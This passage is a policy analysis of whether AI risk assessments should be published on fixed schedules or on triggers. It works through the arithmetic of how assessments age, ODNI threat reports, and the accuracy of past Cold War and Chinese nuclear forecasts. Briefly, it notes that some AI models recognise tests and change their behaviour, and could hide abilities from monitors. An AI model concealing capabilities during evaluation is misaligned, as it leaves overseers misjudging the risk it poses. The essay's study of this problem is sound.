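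Officials are mostly pleased with the result. In the foreword to a progress report (UK government, 2026), the security minister called the government's approach to risk assessment "robust and agile". The Royal Academy of Engineering had already welcomed progress on its 13 recommendations in *Academy comments on Government response to COVID Inquiry Module*. The minister was describing his own government's work and the Academy had proposed the change, so neither is a neutral judge. Officials were more cautious in 2025, when they said their reforms had to go further and promised another review of the method.

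### Two products and one team

The main objection to combining schedules and triggers is that it adds a second product without adding staff. The people who understand a risk well enough to write an update are usually the ones who should be preparing the next full edition. For example, Clare and Prunkl worked on the October update while they were lead writers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Full assessments take a lot of work in Britain too, where officials used 25,000 pieces of data for the one behind the 2023 register.

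Readers also have to work out which document is current. In December 2025, someone who wanted the latest from the International AI Safety Report needed the October update for capabilities, the November update for safeguards and the January edition for everything else. A specialist in a ministry can manage this, but it is harder for the local groups of police, fire and health services that plan for emergencies in Britain. The Royal Academy of Engineering found that groups short of time or money already struggled to keep up with changes.

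The engineers' answer was to state what has changed since the last edition and what hasn't. The UK government listed 11 changes in 2025, but it didn't distinguish risks that officials had checked and left alone from risks they hadn't looked at again. A "last reviewed" date beside each risk would solve this with little effort. The Cabinet Office is also developing a digital version of the classified assessment, in which departments update their own risks, so at least officials could consult one current document.

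Clear labels would resolve most of the confusion, but not the shortage of analysts. Supporters of combining the methods reply that an update can be short and cover only what has changed, as the two AI updates did. The full edition could also come out less often, leaving more time for updates. This would be sensible for flooding, but for AI it depends on whether analysts can reliably tell which parts have changed, and therefore on the quality of the triggers.

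### What the disagreement turns on

People who favour schedules, triggers or a mixture mostly agree that an assessment should be sound and arrive in time to use. They disagree about several matters of fact, beginning with how fast an assessment ages. A yearly report with occasional corrections is enough if the main judgements stay sound for a year and only the test scores go out of date. But if the judgements become wrong within a few months, even two updates a year will leave readers misinformed much of the time.

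The case for schedules also assumes that regular assessors are usually right. If they repeatedly overlook new technologies or misjudge their effects, publishing more often will only spread the same mistakes faster. Triggers, meanwhile, can start an assessment too late. An assessment that begins after an accident can't protect the first victims, and one that begins when a company finishes a model may have only days or weeks to influence the release.

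The conditions that matter most may also not be measurable. The tests available in 2025 couldn't settle whether several leading models would help someone build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues add that some models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour, so a model could cross a capability threshold undetected. Even when a measurement is good, somebody has to act on it. A company knows its model best but loses money if the trigger fires, while a government agency has less to lose but may depend on the company for its evidence.

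The last dispute is about expiry dates. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then in use could look ill-conceived after another year or two. A sunset clause would force lawmakers to reconsider an outdated threshold, but if they were too busy or too divided to agree on a new one, the duty to assess would expire along with the old threshold.

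## How quickly a yearly assessment goes out of date

A risk assessment starts going out of date before it is published, because officials have to stop adding information before they can finish it. How far it falls behind depends on the time between editions, how long each edition takes to produce and how fast the technology changes. A government can choose the time between editions and can usually shorten production, but it has little control over how fast AI improves.

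### The arithmetic of age

Let T be the interval between editions and L the production time, both in months. A new edition is already L months old when it reaches its readers. They rely on it for the next T months, so its age climbs steadily from L to L + T. On a day chosen at random, a reader will on average find it halfway through that climb:

average age = L + T/2

greatest age = L + T

If a yearly report takes a month to produce (T = 12, L = 1), its information is 7 months old on average and 13 months old just before the next edition arrives.

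If a capability doubles every d months, then over the age of an assessment it grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(age/d)

Suppose a capability doubles every four months. It would grow by a factor of 3.4 by the time a yearly report reached its average age of 7 months, and by a factor of 9.5 by the report's greatest age of 13 months. If officials published every three months instead, with the same one-month production time, the average age would be 2.5 months and the greatest 4 months, and the capability would grow by factors of 1.5 and 2.

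The figure of 3.4 slightly understates the problem because growth compounds, so an edition falls behind fastest in its last few months. If someone consulted the yearly report on many random days, the capability would have grown fourfold on average.

Writing reports faster helps less than publishing them more often. If officials could write the yearly report instantly, growth by the time it reached its average age would fall only from 3.4 times to 2.8 times. Production time matters more when reports are more frequent. A month of production accounts for a seventh of the yearly report's average age, but two-fifths of the quarterly report's. This favours short interim updates, which officials can write quickly and publish often.

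### How fast AI is changing

The best-known estimate of d for AI comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to the models. They then estimate the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that added more long tasks, put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months.

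The October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report records growth in task length that implies a doubling time of under four and a half months, which fits the faster estimate.

The table shows how much the task length grows over the age of an assessment, with a production time of one month.

| Doubling time | Yearly report, average age | Yearly report, greatest age | Quarterly report, average age | Quarterly report, greatest age |
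|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.4 times | 9.5 times | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| 4.3 months | 3.1 times | 8.1 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 7 months | 2.0 times | 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |

Even at the slower rate, a yearly report is typically a full doubling behind, while a quarterly report is no more than one doubling behind at all three rates.

METR's measure uses self-contained tasks with clear right answers, unlike most jobs, and reveals little about a model's skill in biology or persuasion. Success half the time is also a low standard for many purposes. When Kwa and colleagues required an 80% success rate, the tasks models could complete were about five times shorter. A tool that works half the time may be enough for a hacker who can try the same attack a hundred times, but not for a hospital choosing software to defend its network. The January estimate also predates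 the models of the past ten months.

More importantly, risk doesn't rise in proportion to task length. If an attack takes a skilled person a week, a model that improves from one-hour to two-hour tasks may add nothing to the risk, while a later doubling, from four days to eight, could add a great deal. The growth formula therefore gives a rough idea of how much the evidence has changed since an assessment closed, but someone still has to work out whether the risk has changed too.

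Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by merging many tests into one scale. Progress on it is measured in points per year, so there is no doubling time to estimate. In September 2026 the group reported that the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a yearly report is 8 points behind at its average age and 15 points behind at its oldest. Both gaps are larger than the 5 points by which Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record in November, according to *The Epoch Brief*.

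The index covers a wider range of abilities than METR's measure, but because it combines them into one score, risk assessors could miss a sudden improvement in hacking that raised the overall score only modestly.

### Why a trigger can beat a schedule

Engineers face a similar choice with sensors, which can report at fixed times or only when what they measure has changed by a set amount. In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Åström and Bernhardsson (1999) worked out which method gives the smaller error when both report equally often.

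The simplest case is a random walk, a quantity that drifts up or down unpredictably. Here, that quantity is the gap between the true level of a risk and the level given in the latest assessment. Each new assessment resets the gap to zero, and then the drift resumes. The calculation squares the gap so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. For simplicity, the units here make the average squared gap grow by 1 each month.

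With assessments every h months, the average squared gap t months after the last one is t. It rises linearly from 0 to h between assessments, so its mean over that time is h/2.

With a trigger, officials reassess when the gap reaches a boundary, a, in either direction. The mean squared gap then takes three steps to find:

1. The squared gap grows by 1 a month on average, and it equals a² when the trigger fires. The average wait is therefore a² months. For the trigger to fire as often as the schedule, on average, a² must equal h.
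2. In a random walk of this kind, the fourth power of the gap grows, on average, at six times the squared gap. It reaches a⁴ when the trigger fires, so the squared gap, added up over the whole wait, comes to a⁴/6 on average.
3. Dividing this total by the average wait, a², gives a mean squared gap of a²/6, which is h/6.

The trigger therefore cuts the mean squared error to a third for the same number of assessments. A government using a fixed schedule would need three assessments a year to match the accuracy of a trigger that fires once a year on average. Officials on a schedule reassess after quiet months, when little has changed, and keep using a badly wrong assessment through busy ones.

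This is the best theoretical argument for event-triggered assessment, but it assumes that somebody watches the gap constantly, measures it exactly and responds instantly, none of which governments can do perfectly.

The trigger's advantage shrinks when assessments take longer to produce. If an assessment takes L months, the risk keeps drifting while officials write, which adds L to the mean squared error under both methods. With a production time of one month and an average interval of 12 months, the error is 7 under the schedule and 3 under the trigger, a ratio of 2.3. With an average interval of three months, the ratio falls to 1.7. These figures also assume that officials can begin a new assessment while they are still writing the last one, which a small team may be unable to do.

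Monitoring also costs money, because a government has to pay people to test models, gather incident reports and interpret both, whereas an electronic sensor can check its reading all day for almost nothing. If monitoring costs as much as two extra assessments a year, the government could run three scheduled assessments a year for the same money and get the same accuracy.

Inexact monitoring is the most dangerous departure from the theory. If a model hides an ability during tests, officials may believe the gap is small and leave an old assessment in place indefinitely. A schedule limits the assessment's age to L + T, whatever the monitors have missed. The new edition may repeat the mistake, but its authors may also look at evidence that the monitors don't collect. This is a good reason to keep a scheduled assessment as a backstop even where a trigger works well.

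### When progress is predictable

A trigger has no advantage over a fixed schedule if the technology improves at a steady, known rate. If task length doubled exactly every four months, a rule requiring a new assessment at each doubling would produce one every four months. Officials could get the same result by setting dates in advance, without paying anybody to watch for the doubling. If the International AI Safety Report promised an update at every doubling, it would be adopting something close to a four-month schedule.

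Predictable growth also lets assessors include the trend in the report, so that readers can correct for an estimate's age. If task length has been doubling every four months, a reader can multiply an eight-month-old estimate by four.

AI progress is only partly predictable. METR and Epoch AI have both found fairly regular trends over several years, but Claude Fable 5.2 rose above the earlier trend in Epoch's index. Shorter intervals between assessments work well for predictable progress, while a trigger is most useful when it responds to departures from the forecast. For example, officials could publish the length of task they expect AI models to complete in each of the next four quarters and promise a review if any model doubled the forecast. They would not need to reassess every time a model improved as expected, and they would find out quickly if their view of the trend was wrong.

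### How old the Annual Threat Assessment gets

ODNI has not published any edition of the Annual Threat Assessment by its legal due date. The *2021 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2021), the first under the new law, came out ten weeks late. The *2022 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2022) was about four weeks late, and the edition released in March 2023 (ODNI, 2023) was late by a similar amount. The delay then grew to five weeks in 2024, according to ODNI's announcement (2024), and to seven weeks in 2025 (HSToday, *ODNI’s 2025 Annual Threat Assessment Warns of Intensifying Global Challenges from China*, 2025).

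| Edition | Legal due date | Publication date | Days after due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 February | 13 April | 71 |
| 2022 | 7 February | 8 March | 29 |
| 2023 | 6 February | 8 March | 30 |
| 2024 | 5 February | 11 March | 35 |
| 2025 | 3 February | 25 March | 50 |
| 2026 | 2 February | 18 March | 44 |

An edition published after the due date may still have complied with the law, which requires the director to send the report to Congress by that date but sets no deadline for publishing it. ODNI put 5 February on the cover of the 2024 edition, so the committees may have received it on time and the public five weeks later. The 2021 and 2026 editions missed the deadline, because both include information from after it. Officials had a reasonable excuse in 2021, because Trump had signed the law only five weeks before the report was due and a new administration had taken office in between.

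A late report can be fresher than a punctual one. ODNI closed the 2024 edition to new information on 22 January, so it was seven weeks old when the public saw it. The 2021 edition used information up to 9 April and came out four days later. The 2026 edition was published just as quickly after its cutoff. Strictly enforcing Congress's February deadline might therefore not make the public version any fresher unless Congress also limited the time between closing the report and publishing it.

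The interval between editions matters more than either date. The 2024 edition remained the latest until 25 March 2025, when Gabbard presented its successor to the Senate (Gabbard, 2025, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*). By then the 2024 edition's information was 14 months old. At METR's faster rate, the length of tasks AI could complete would have grown more than ninefold in that time. At the same rate, it would have grown about fourfold between the 2026 edition's closing date and 5 December 2026. The next edition is due on 1 February 2027, when the current one will be 324 days old.

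### What the reports contain about AI

Specific statements go out of date fastest, and the 2026 edition contains few about AI. ODNI named no AI model and gave no test score or other measure of what AI can do. The AI section covers broad uses, such as choosing military targets, designing weapons and analysing intelligence. ODNI also described China as the most capable competitor and wrote that China hopes to lead the world in AI by 2030. It was far more precise about other threats, estimating that ISIS has between 12,000 and 18,000 members and that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

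The section on cyber threats covers hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as criminal groups that lock up their victims' data and demand a ransom, but it doesn't mention AI. ODNI linked AI to hacking only in a clause of the AI section, where it wrote that AI could "influence offensive and defensive cyber operations".

The report's age did not cause this gap. On the day ODNI published the report, Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, gave senators a warning that the report lacked, that AI would probably accelerate cyber threats. Her example was from August 2025, when hackers used an AI tool to steal data and extort money from government bodies, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. The agencies had known about this case long enough to include it, since the report's cyber section covers a hack from three days before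 the report closed.

Earlier editions show the delay that a yearly cycle can cause, but also a loss of detail that the cycle doesn't explain. The U.S. Intelligence Community warned in the 2023 edition that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could "prevent dangerous outcomes". But the section on new technology didn't discuss generative AI, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT about ten weeks before the report's date. It instead counted the world's most powerful supercomputers, listing 173 in China and 128 in the United States. Those figures were for June 2022, so they were about nine months old when the report became public.

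Generative AI appeared in the same part of the 2024 edition, published more than 15 months after ChatGPT came out. The agencies warned of AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons, and reported that Russia was using AI to make deepfakes and developing the ability to fool experts. Their general warning was milder than before and no longer included the phrase about dangerous outcomes. Taylor (2024), in *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report*, quoted the agencies as saying that the speed of new technology made it "challenging" to shape norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics.

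The 2026 edition was less specific than the 2024 edition about how AI could help an attacker. A company wondering whether to prepare for viruses written with AI would have found a clearer warning in the earlier edition. More frequent assessments would not have fixed this, because officials can update a vague paragraph without making it more specific.

### Whether Mythos made the report out of date

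An average rate of progress is a poor guide to how long an assessment will last if a single release can change what attackers can do. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its model for finding and exploiting software flaws, in April 2026, less than seven weeks after the threat assessment closed. At METR's faster rate, task length grows by a factor of at most 1.3 in that period, so by the formula the assessment was still nearly current.

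The April announcement of Mythos didn't make any statement about AI in ODNI's March report false. The report said that AI could influence cyber operations, and Mythos was a good example. In this narrow sense, the report was too general to go out of date. If it had said that no AI model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software without an expert's help, the announcement would have given readers a clear reason to stop relying on that judgement. A specific judgement can fail quickly, but readers can tell when it has failed, and until then they can use it to decide what to protect.

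The cyber section did become less useful. A security manager who relied on it in March would have prepared for the familiar hostile states and ransom gangs. By May, the manager also needed to know how soon those groups might have a tool like Mythos, and the report contained no estimate. Gabbard's testimony shows that the section was already incomplete when it was published, and Mythos made the omission more serious.

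ODNI has some good reasons for writing in general terms. The report covers the whole world in about 30 pages and concentrates on threats over the coming year. A list of the best models written in March would have been wrong by summer. The agencies also mainly study foreign threats, and Anthropic is an American company. But a report can describe a rate of change without ranking companies, and foreign hackers can use American software. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in the year the report covers, so a forecast for that year needs at least a rough estimate of the pace.

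Another defence is that the public report is only part of what the government reads. In the foreword to the 2026 edition, ODNI offered policymakers more information "in a classified setting", and it made nearly the same offer in 2024. A classified version may well have named models and described what they could do. Intelligence officers can also brief ministers and committee members at any time, so the government did not have to wait for the next yearly report to act on Mythos that spring.

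This defence is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. It also doesn't help the companies and local police forces that see only the public version. Even inside government, an offer of more information is useful only to people who know what to ask. A senator who found nothing about AI in the cyber section had less reason to request a private briefing on it.

Later public assessments can also fill part of the gap. In 2024 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, gave a House subcommittee its own report, *2024 Worldwide Threat Assessment* (Kruse, 2024). The report used information up to 5 April, 74 days after ODNI had closed its edition, so someone who read both had a more recent picture, at least of military threats.

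The two agencies would help their readers more if they spread their reports across the year. In 2024 both closed their assessments between late January and early April, so readers then had a long wait for the next round. If ODNI published every February and the Defense Intelligence Agency every August, Congress would get a new assessment every six months without either agency writing an extra report. Assuming each report takes a month to produce, the information in the newest one would never be more than 7 months old, compared with 13 now. However, each agency would have to cover AI well enough to stand in for the other.

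## How accurate recurring assessments of technology have been

Publishing an assessment more often keeps it current but doesn't ensure that it is right. Measuring the accuracy of recurring assessments requires comparing their forecasts with what later happened. Intelligence agencies seldom do this, according to *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), one of the few large studies to make that comparison. Analysts rarely attach numbers to their forecasts, their employers don't routinely track outcomes, and some may fear what checking would reveal.

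### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have one without the other. If it rains on 40% of days, someone who forecasts a 40% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

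The Brier score measures both qualities at once. For each forecast, the scorer takes the probability, f, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(f − o)²

Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

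The accuracy of a forecast can be measured only if the forecaster says what will happen, by when and how probable it is. No outcome can contradict a forecast that something "could" or "might" happen, which makes such wording safe for the forecaster. Vague wording also misleads readers. In 1961 American military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts that the general who wrote the phrase expected readers to take it as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

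### What 1,514 Canadian forecasts show

Mandel and Barnes studied forecasts that 15 analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011 in the Middle East and Africa Division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises the country's senior officials. The division gave forecasts numerical probabilities in the internal versions of its reports but left the numbers out of the finished ones. Two experts from outside the division judged whether each event had happened. The researchers scored 1,514 forecasts after removing those with no number or no clear outcome, and a few others.

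In 94% of their forecasts, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. Assigning every event the same probability, based on how often such events happened, would have scored 0.240. The analysts' forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

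The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They were right more often than their probabilities implied, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Readers would have done better to treat the analysts' 75% as 90%, and their 90% as near certainty. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same pattern when they scored about 2,000 forecasts that used words such as "likely". Training may be one cause. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies constantly warn analysts about overconfidence and almost never about underconfidence.

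Leaving out the vaguest forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. But when the researchers counted every forecast without a number as a fifty-fifty guess, the Brier score rose only to 0.097. The result is therefore solid, and it supports the idea that people who assess the same subject year after year can become good at it. Senior analysts were also better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

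The study is weak evidence about technology forecasts, though. Its forecasts were mostly about politics in two regions and covered no more than about a year. In one, analysts judged it very unlikely that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. Analysts can often get questions like this right by expecting things to stay as they are, which is a poor rule for a technology that doubles its performance every few months. Technology forecasts also tend to cover longer periods, and some concern a machine that does not yet exist. The study could score only the forecasts that analysts made, not their failures to anticipate a development at all, which may be the most serious errors when a technology is new.

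The best records of regular technology forecasts come from nuclear weapons, because governments estimated the same things repeatedly and later learned the true answers.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts first estimated when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb in October 1946. They gave a range of 1950 to 1953 and called any such estimate "at best educated guesswork". *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how the estimate changed over the next three years. In December 1947 the analysts doubted that the Soviets could produce a bomb before 1953, but would not name a probable date. By July 1948 they gave mid-1953 as the probable date and thought it only "remotely possible" that the bomb would be ready by mid-1950 (Atomic Archive, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). They repeated both dates on 24 August 1949.

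The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb five days after the report, almost four years before the date the report had given as most probable.

The United States detected the Soviet test by monitoring the air. By the spring of 1949, the Defense Department was routinely operating a surveillance network to detect foreign nuclear tests, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. On 9 September, the CIA's director gave President Truman a report of abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. The first explanation he suggested was an atomic explosion in Asia (Burr, 2019). The CIA's review that October, *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), contrasted the timing of the test with an official estimate of 1 July, which had given mid-1950 as the earliest possible date.

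The error came mostly from assuming that the Soviets would be short of uranium. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while the Soviets had to use ore that was often only 1% or 2% uranium. Western countries had also restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. Analysts concluded that the shortage would hold the Soviets back, whatever help they had from captured German scientists or from spies. The analysts based their estimates of Soviet reserves on prewar geological surveys and didn't know that the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

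Strong evidence against the assumption came as early as January 1947, when a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, revealed that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The United States produced three to five tons a year. The only use for so much calcium of that purity was extracting uranium metal from its ore, and the CIA later tested samples and confirmed that they were suitable. The analysts themselves calculated that the Soviets could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

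In June 1947 the analysts compared this evidence with their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves and trusted the estimate. They wrote that the calcium seemed to point to two large reactors, but that the Soviets didn't have enough uranium to run them. A year later they learned that the reserves were larger than they had thought. They raised their estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could make, but didn't change their predicted date for the first one.

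Steury writes that the forecasts became "more precise but less accurate". Regular repetition can easily have this effect. An analyst writing a new edition starts with the old date and needs a good reason to change it but none to keep it. Each time colleagues approve the date, it looks better supported, although they may have added no evidence. Analysts then interpret new facts to fit the estimate. An analyst new to the subject in 1947 who compared the calcium figures with the geological surveys would at least have had to ask which was wrong.

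Lack of attention made this worse. The office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. Its analysts considered it more urgent to work out whether the Soviet Union meant to start a war, and they correctly judged that it probably didn't.

### Counting Soviet missiles

Over the next two decades the agencies first expected the Soviet Union to have far too many long-range missiles, and then far too few. The table counts launchers for intercontinental missiles, which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. It is based on figures in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, in which Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst and diplomat, compared the estimates with the true numbers.

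| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400 to 700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500 to 800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The overestimates created the "missile gap", a widespread belief that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. The overestimates began after the Soviets tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. Earlier estimates had put the first working missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was nearly right. Garthoff describes the later estimates as a "somewhat panicked reaction". The agencies had little hard information and thought it more prudent to assume the worst. The CIA later argued in *History of the 'Missile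 Gap'* (1968) that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but hadn't caused it, because Soviet successes had also alarmed politicians and the public.

In 1961, satellite photographs disproved the supposed missile gap by showing that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of its cumbersome first intercontinental missiles and was waiting for a better model. US intelligence agencies cut their forecast of Soviet missile numbers that September, three months after the June edition, instead of waiting for the next annual one.

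After overestimating the number of Soviet missile launchers, US intelligence agencies overcorrected. They assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred would do. In a later review, *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, the CIA concluded that it had underestimated the number of launchers by about as much as it had overestimated them in the previous decade. The agencies forecast the next year or two more accurately, because they could count the silos under construction.

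Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, measured the underestimates in a 1976 essay reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009). He examined 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that US defence secretaries had presented to Congress between 1962 and 1972. Most gave a range. The true number was above the middle of the range 49 times, and the top of the range was at least as high as the true number only nine times. Wohlstetter was testing the belief, held by many supporters of arms control, that officials habitually exaggerated Soviet plans and so drove an arms race.

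The critic Michael Nacht replied that the forecasts had at least improved. Wohlstetter answered with an imaginary forecaster who predicts every year that an enemy will add 10 missiles, while the enemy adds 100. In the first year he predicts a total of 10, and the true total is 100. In the tenth year he predicts 910 and the true total is 1,000, so he appears to be 91% accurate, even though he still predicts only a tenth of the annual increase. The fair test is to compare the predicted increase with the actual increase. Wohlstetter did this for the intercontinental missile forecasts made between 1962 and 1969, allowing for silos already finished or under construction. The typical predicted increase was about a third of the actual increase, and the forecasts got worse over time.

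Other critics rejected Wohlstetter's conclusion altogether. An article in The New York Review of Books argued that over 20 years the Soviet threat had rarely exceeded the agencies' "worst case", and that experts had usually exaggerated it. Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone said he was attacking a straw man, since no serious analyst believed that officials always overestimated.

Wohlstetter and his critics were partly counting different things. The 51 forecasts he studied began in 1962, just after the worst exaggerations, and covered only the numbers of missiles and bombers, not how well the weapons worked. They were also not independent tests, because many concerned the same Soviet build-up. But his critics' claim about worst cases doesn't fit his sample, and later work by Garthoff and the CIA supports him on the 1960s. Together the two periods suggest that the agencies held a strong belief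 about what the Soviets wanted and replaced it with another when it proved wrong, rather than having a permanent bias in either direction.

Embarrassment may explain why the agencies were so slow to abandon the second belief. In January 1964 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, reminded Congress that they had consistently overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, just as they were starting to underestimate it. The US Air Force had long predicted higher numbers than everyone else. Its forecasts moved towards the official consensus each year and joined it in autumn 1967, after a year in which the count of Soviet silos had risen by 380. The yearly process had led the Air Force to give up its higher forecasts just as the evidence was beginning to support them.

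Garthoff thinks the underestimates made the real build-up more alarming when it came, which contributed to a second missile scare in the 1970s. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, links that growing sense of vulnerability to worsening relations between the two countries.

Repeating the estimate yearly did work for Soviet shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe and Asia. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to stop at 250 launchers. They raised the figure to between 275 and 300 in June 1961, 350 to 450 that September, 550 to 650 in July 1962 and 700 to 750 in March 1963. The actual peak was 709. Here too the agencies had started with a wrong idea of what the Soviets needed, but they could see new sites under construction, and each time they revised the earlier figure to fit what they saw.

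### China's nuclear warheads

The Pentagon's yearly report to Congress on China's armed forces is a modern version of the same exercise. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 nuclear warheads and would double that number within ten years. The table compares each edition's forecast with what the next edition contained.

| Edition | Forecast | Next edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Double the low 200s within a decade | Forecast raised to at least 1,000 by 2030 |
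| 2021 | Up to 700 by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030 | More than 400 warheads |
| 2022 | About 1,500 by 2035 | More than 500 warheads |
| 2023 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | More than 600 warheads |
| 2024 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | Low 600s |
| 2025 | Over 1,000 by 2030 | Still to come |

The Pentagon's 2020 forecast that China's warhead stockpile would double in ten years was badly wrong. Steady growth at that rate would have given China about 300 warheads in 2024. It had more than 600 by then, some 400 above the 2019 level, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report* (2024). But the Pentagon replaced the forecast in the next edition of its report, in November 2021. Because another report was due, officials had to publish a number again, and readers could see how much it had changed. Analysts in the 1960s also had a chance to correct their forecasts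 every year, but they made far less use of it.

The Pentagon's newer forecast, of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, now needs the same scrutiny. In the latest edition, released on 23 December 2025 (Erickson 2025), the Pentagon reported that China's stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024. This was a marked slowdown, since China had previously been adding about 100 warheads a year (The Philadelphia Inquirer 2025). The Pentagon nevertheless kept its forecast. It also gave no figure for 2025, so its newest count was about a year old at publication (Schneider 2026).

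The 2024 edition looks accurate if judged by China's total stockpile, which was still just over 600 warheads a year later, but much worse if judged by growth, as in Wohlstetter's method. To pass 1,000 by 2030, as the edition projected, China would have had to add some 60 to 75 warheads a year from mid-2024, but the next edition reported almost no increase.

Independent counts are consistent with this. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated China's stockpile at about 600 warheads in July 2026. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the number at 620, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). To meet the Pentagon's forecast from 600 in mid-2026, China would need to add roughly 90 to 115 warheads a year, about the pace of its fastest recent years. This is possible, since Kristensen and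 colleagues also say that more warheads are in production, and outside groups may not count exactly what the Pentagon counts. But the Pentagon has kept its forecast despite evidence that should have lowered its confidence somewhat, and it hasn't given a probability that would show whether its confidence fell.

The forecast also depends on what Chinese leaders want. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) argues from Chinese sources that they have always sized their nuclear force to suit whichever country they saw as the main adversary. Many people in Washington think instead that China is racing to match the American arsenal. If Zhang is right, China may stop when its leaders think they have enough to deter the United States, and extrapolating from past growth won't show when that will be. American analysts made the opposite mistake in the 1960s, when they were sure that the Soviets would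 stop early. The next edition should include a second forecast, with its own number, based on Zhang's reading.

### Pandemics and Global Trends

US intelligence agencies warned of the risk of a pandemic in their yearly threat assessments before Covid-19 appeared at the end of 2019. In January 2019 they told Congress that the world remained vulnerable to a flu pandemic or another large outbreak of contagious disease, which could kill or disable huge numbers of people and severely damage the world economy. The previous year they had named the coronavirus that causes Middle East respiratory syndrome among the germs that could start a pandemic if they began to spread easily between people. Covid-19 is caused by a different coronavirus.

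It is hard to know how much credit the agencies deserve for their pandemic warnings. They described the danger well, and a health ministry deciding whether to stockpile masks didn't need to know the year. But they gave no probability, and their warnings changed so little from year to year that a reader in 2019 had no reason to think the danger was closer than before. A warning repeated in every edition will be right if the event ever happens, but readers may stop noticing it. A yearly probability, even a rough one such as a 2% or 3% chance of a severe pandemic in the next 12 months, would have let readers notice a change and let later researchers score the forecast.

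*Global Trends* looked much further ahead. The National Intelligence Council published it every four years, and the 2021 edition described how the world might look in 2040. It projected that AI would improve almost every part of life by then, including health care, transport, education and everyday software, and it treated AI that could match or exceed human understanding as a future possibility. The broad direction looks right so far. But the report gave few milestones before 2040, so a reader in 2023 or 2024 could not have used it to tell whether AI was ahead of schedule. ChatGPT came out some 20 months after the report, and the next edition was not due until 2025.

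In August 2025 ODNI announced that Gabbard had stopped the next edition, accusing its authors of pursuing a political agenda. ODNI also said it was closing the group responsible. The series therefore ended with the 2021 edition, and no official team is assigned to revisit that edition's forecasts for 2040.

### Which errors a different schedule could have cured

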